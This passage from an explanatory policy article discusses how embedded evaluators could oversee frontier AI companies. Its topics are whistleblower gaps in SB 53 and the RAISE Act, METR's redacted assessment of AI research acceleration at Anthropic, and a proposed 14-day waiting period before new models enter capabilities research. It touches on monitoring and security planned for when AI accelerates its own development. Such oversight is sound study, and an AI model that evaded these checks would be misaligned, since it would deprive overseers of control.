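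Employees could fill some of the gap. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a pretraining team who saw colleagues using a new model too early might not qualify. The RAISE Act has no equivalent protection.

### How embedded evaluators could check

Kwon and Casper contrast AI companies with American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in. Embedded evaluators would have a similar role. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to admit such evaluators, who would judge whether its safety practices are adequate and whether it follows them.

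To check a waiting period, an evaluator would need to know when the company finished training a model, which jobs used it over the next 14 days and what those jobs were for. The company's records should show the first two. Deciding what a job was for takes judgement when it mixes safety research with capabilities research, so the evaluator would have to read some of the code and talk to the people who ran the job.

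METR's stay at Anthropic is the best public test of this kind of access. Over 11 weeks, METR interviewed staff and saw data on training and computing power, along with results from unreleased models. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic restricted METR's access but shared much more than METR had expected.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because publishing it might help other AI developers go faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted evidence. Readers still have to take a good deal on trust, and even researchers at METR and Anthropic are unsure how to interpret some of the data.

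This matters because Anthropic plans, according to Rodriguez, to have much stronger security and monitoring in place once AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August, the company said it did not believe it had reached that threshold. METR's best estimate, a doubling of speed, is right at the threshold, and its range of 1.3 to 3 times extends well to either side. Without the redacted evidence, outsiders can't tell how much to trust either answer.

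A waiting period should be much easier to report on. An evaluator could write that the company had kept a new model out of capabilities research for 14 days, or that it had broken the rule twice, without revealing how the company trains its models. But the evaluator would have to be there every time the company finished a model, and an 11-week visit could easily fall between two models.

Companies also still decide which outside evaluators to let in and for how long. Infobae notes that Anthropic invited METR while preparing to sell shares to the public, when a good report would have been especially welcome. METR's findings were unflattering, which suggests that it kept its independence, but unless a law required access, a company that disliked such a report could choose not to invite the evaluator back.

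Even without a law, evaluators could help by letting each company know whether its rivals were waiting. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies that all trusted the same risk assessments could slow down a little at a time, each responding to what the others had done. It calls this arrangement very fragile, since any company could return to racing and the others would probably follow. A fourteen-day wait would be a reasonable start, because a company would lose very little if it waited and its rivals didn't.
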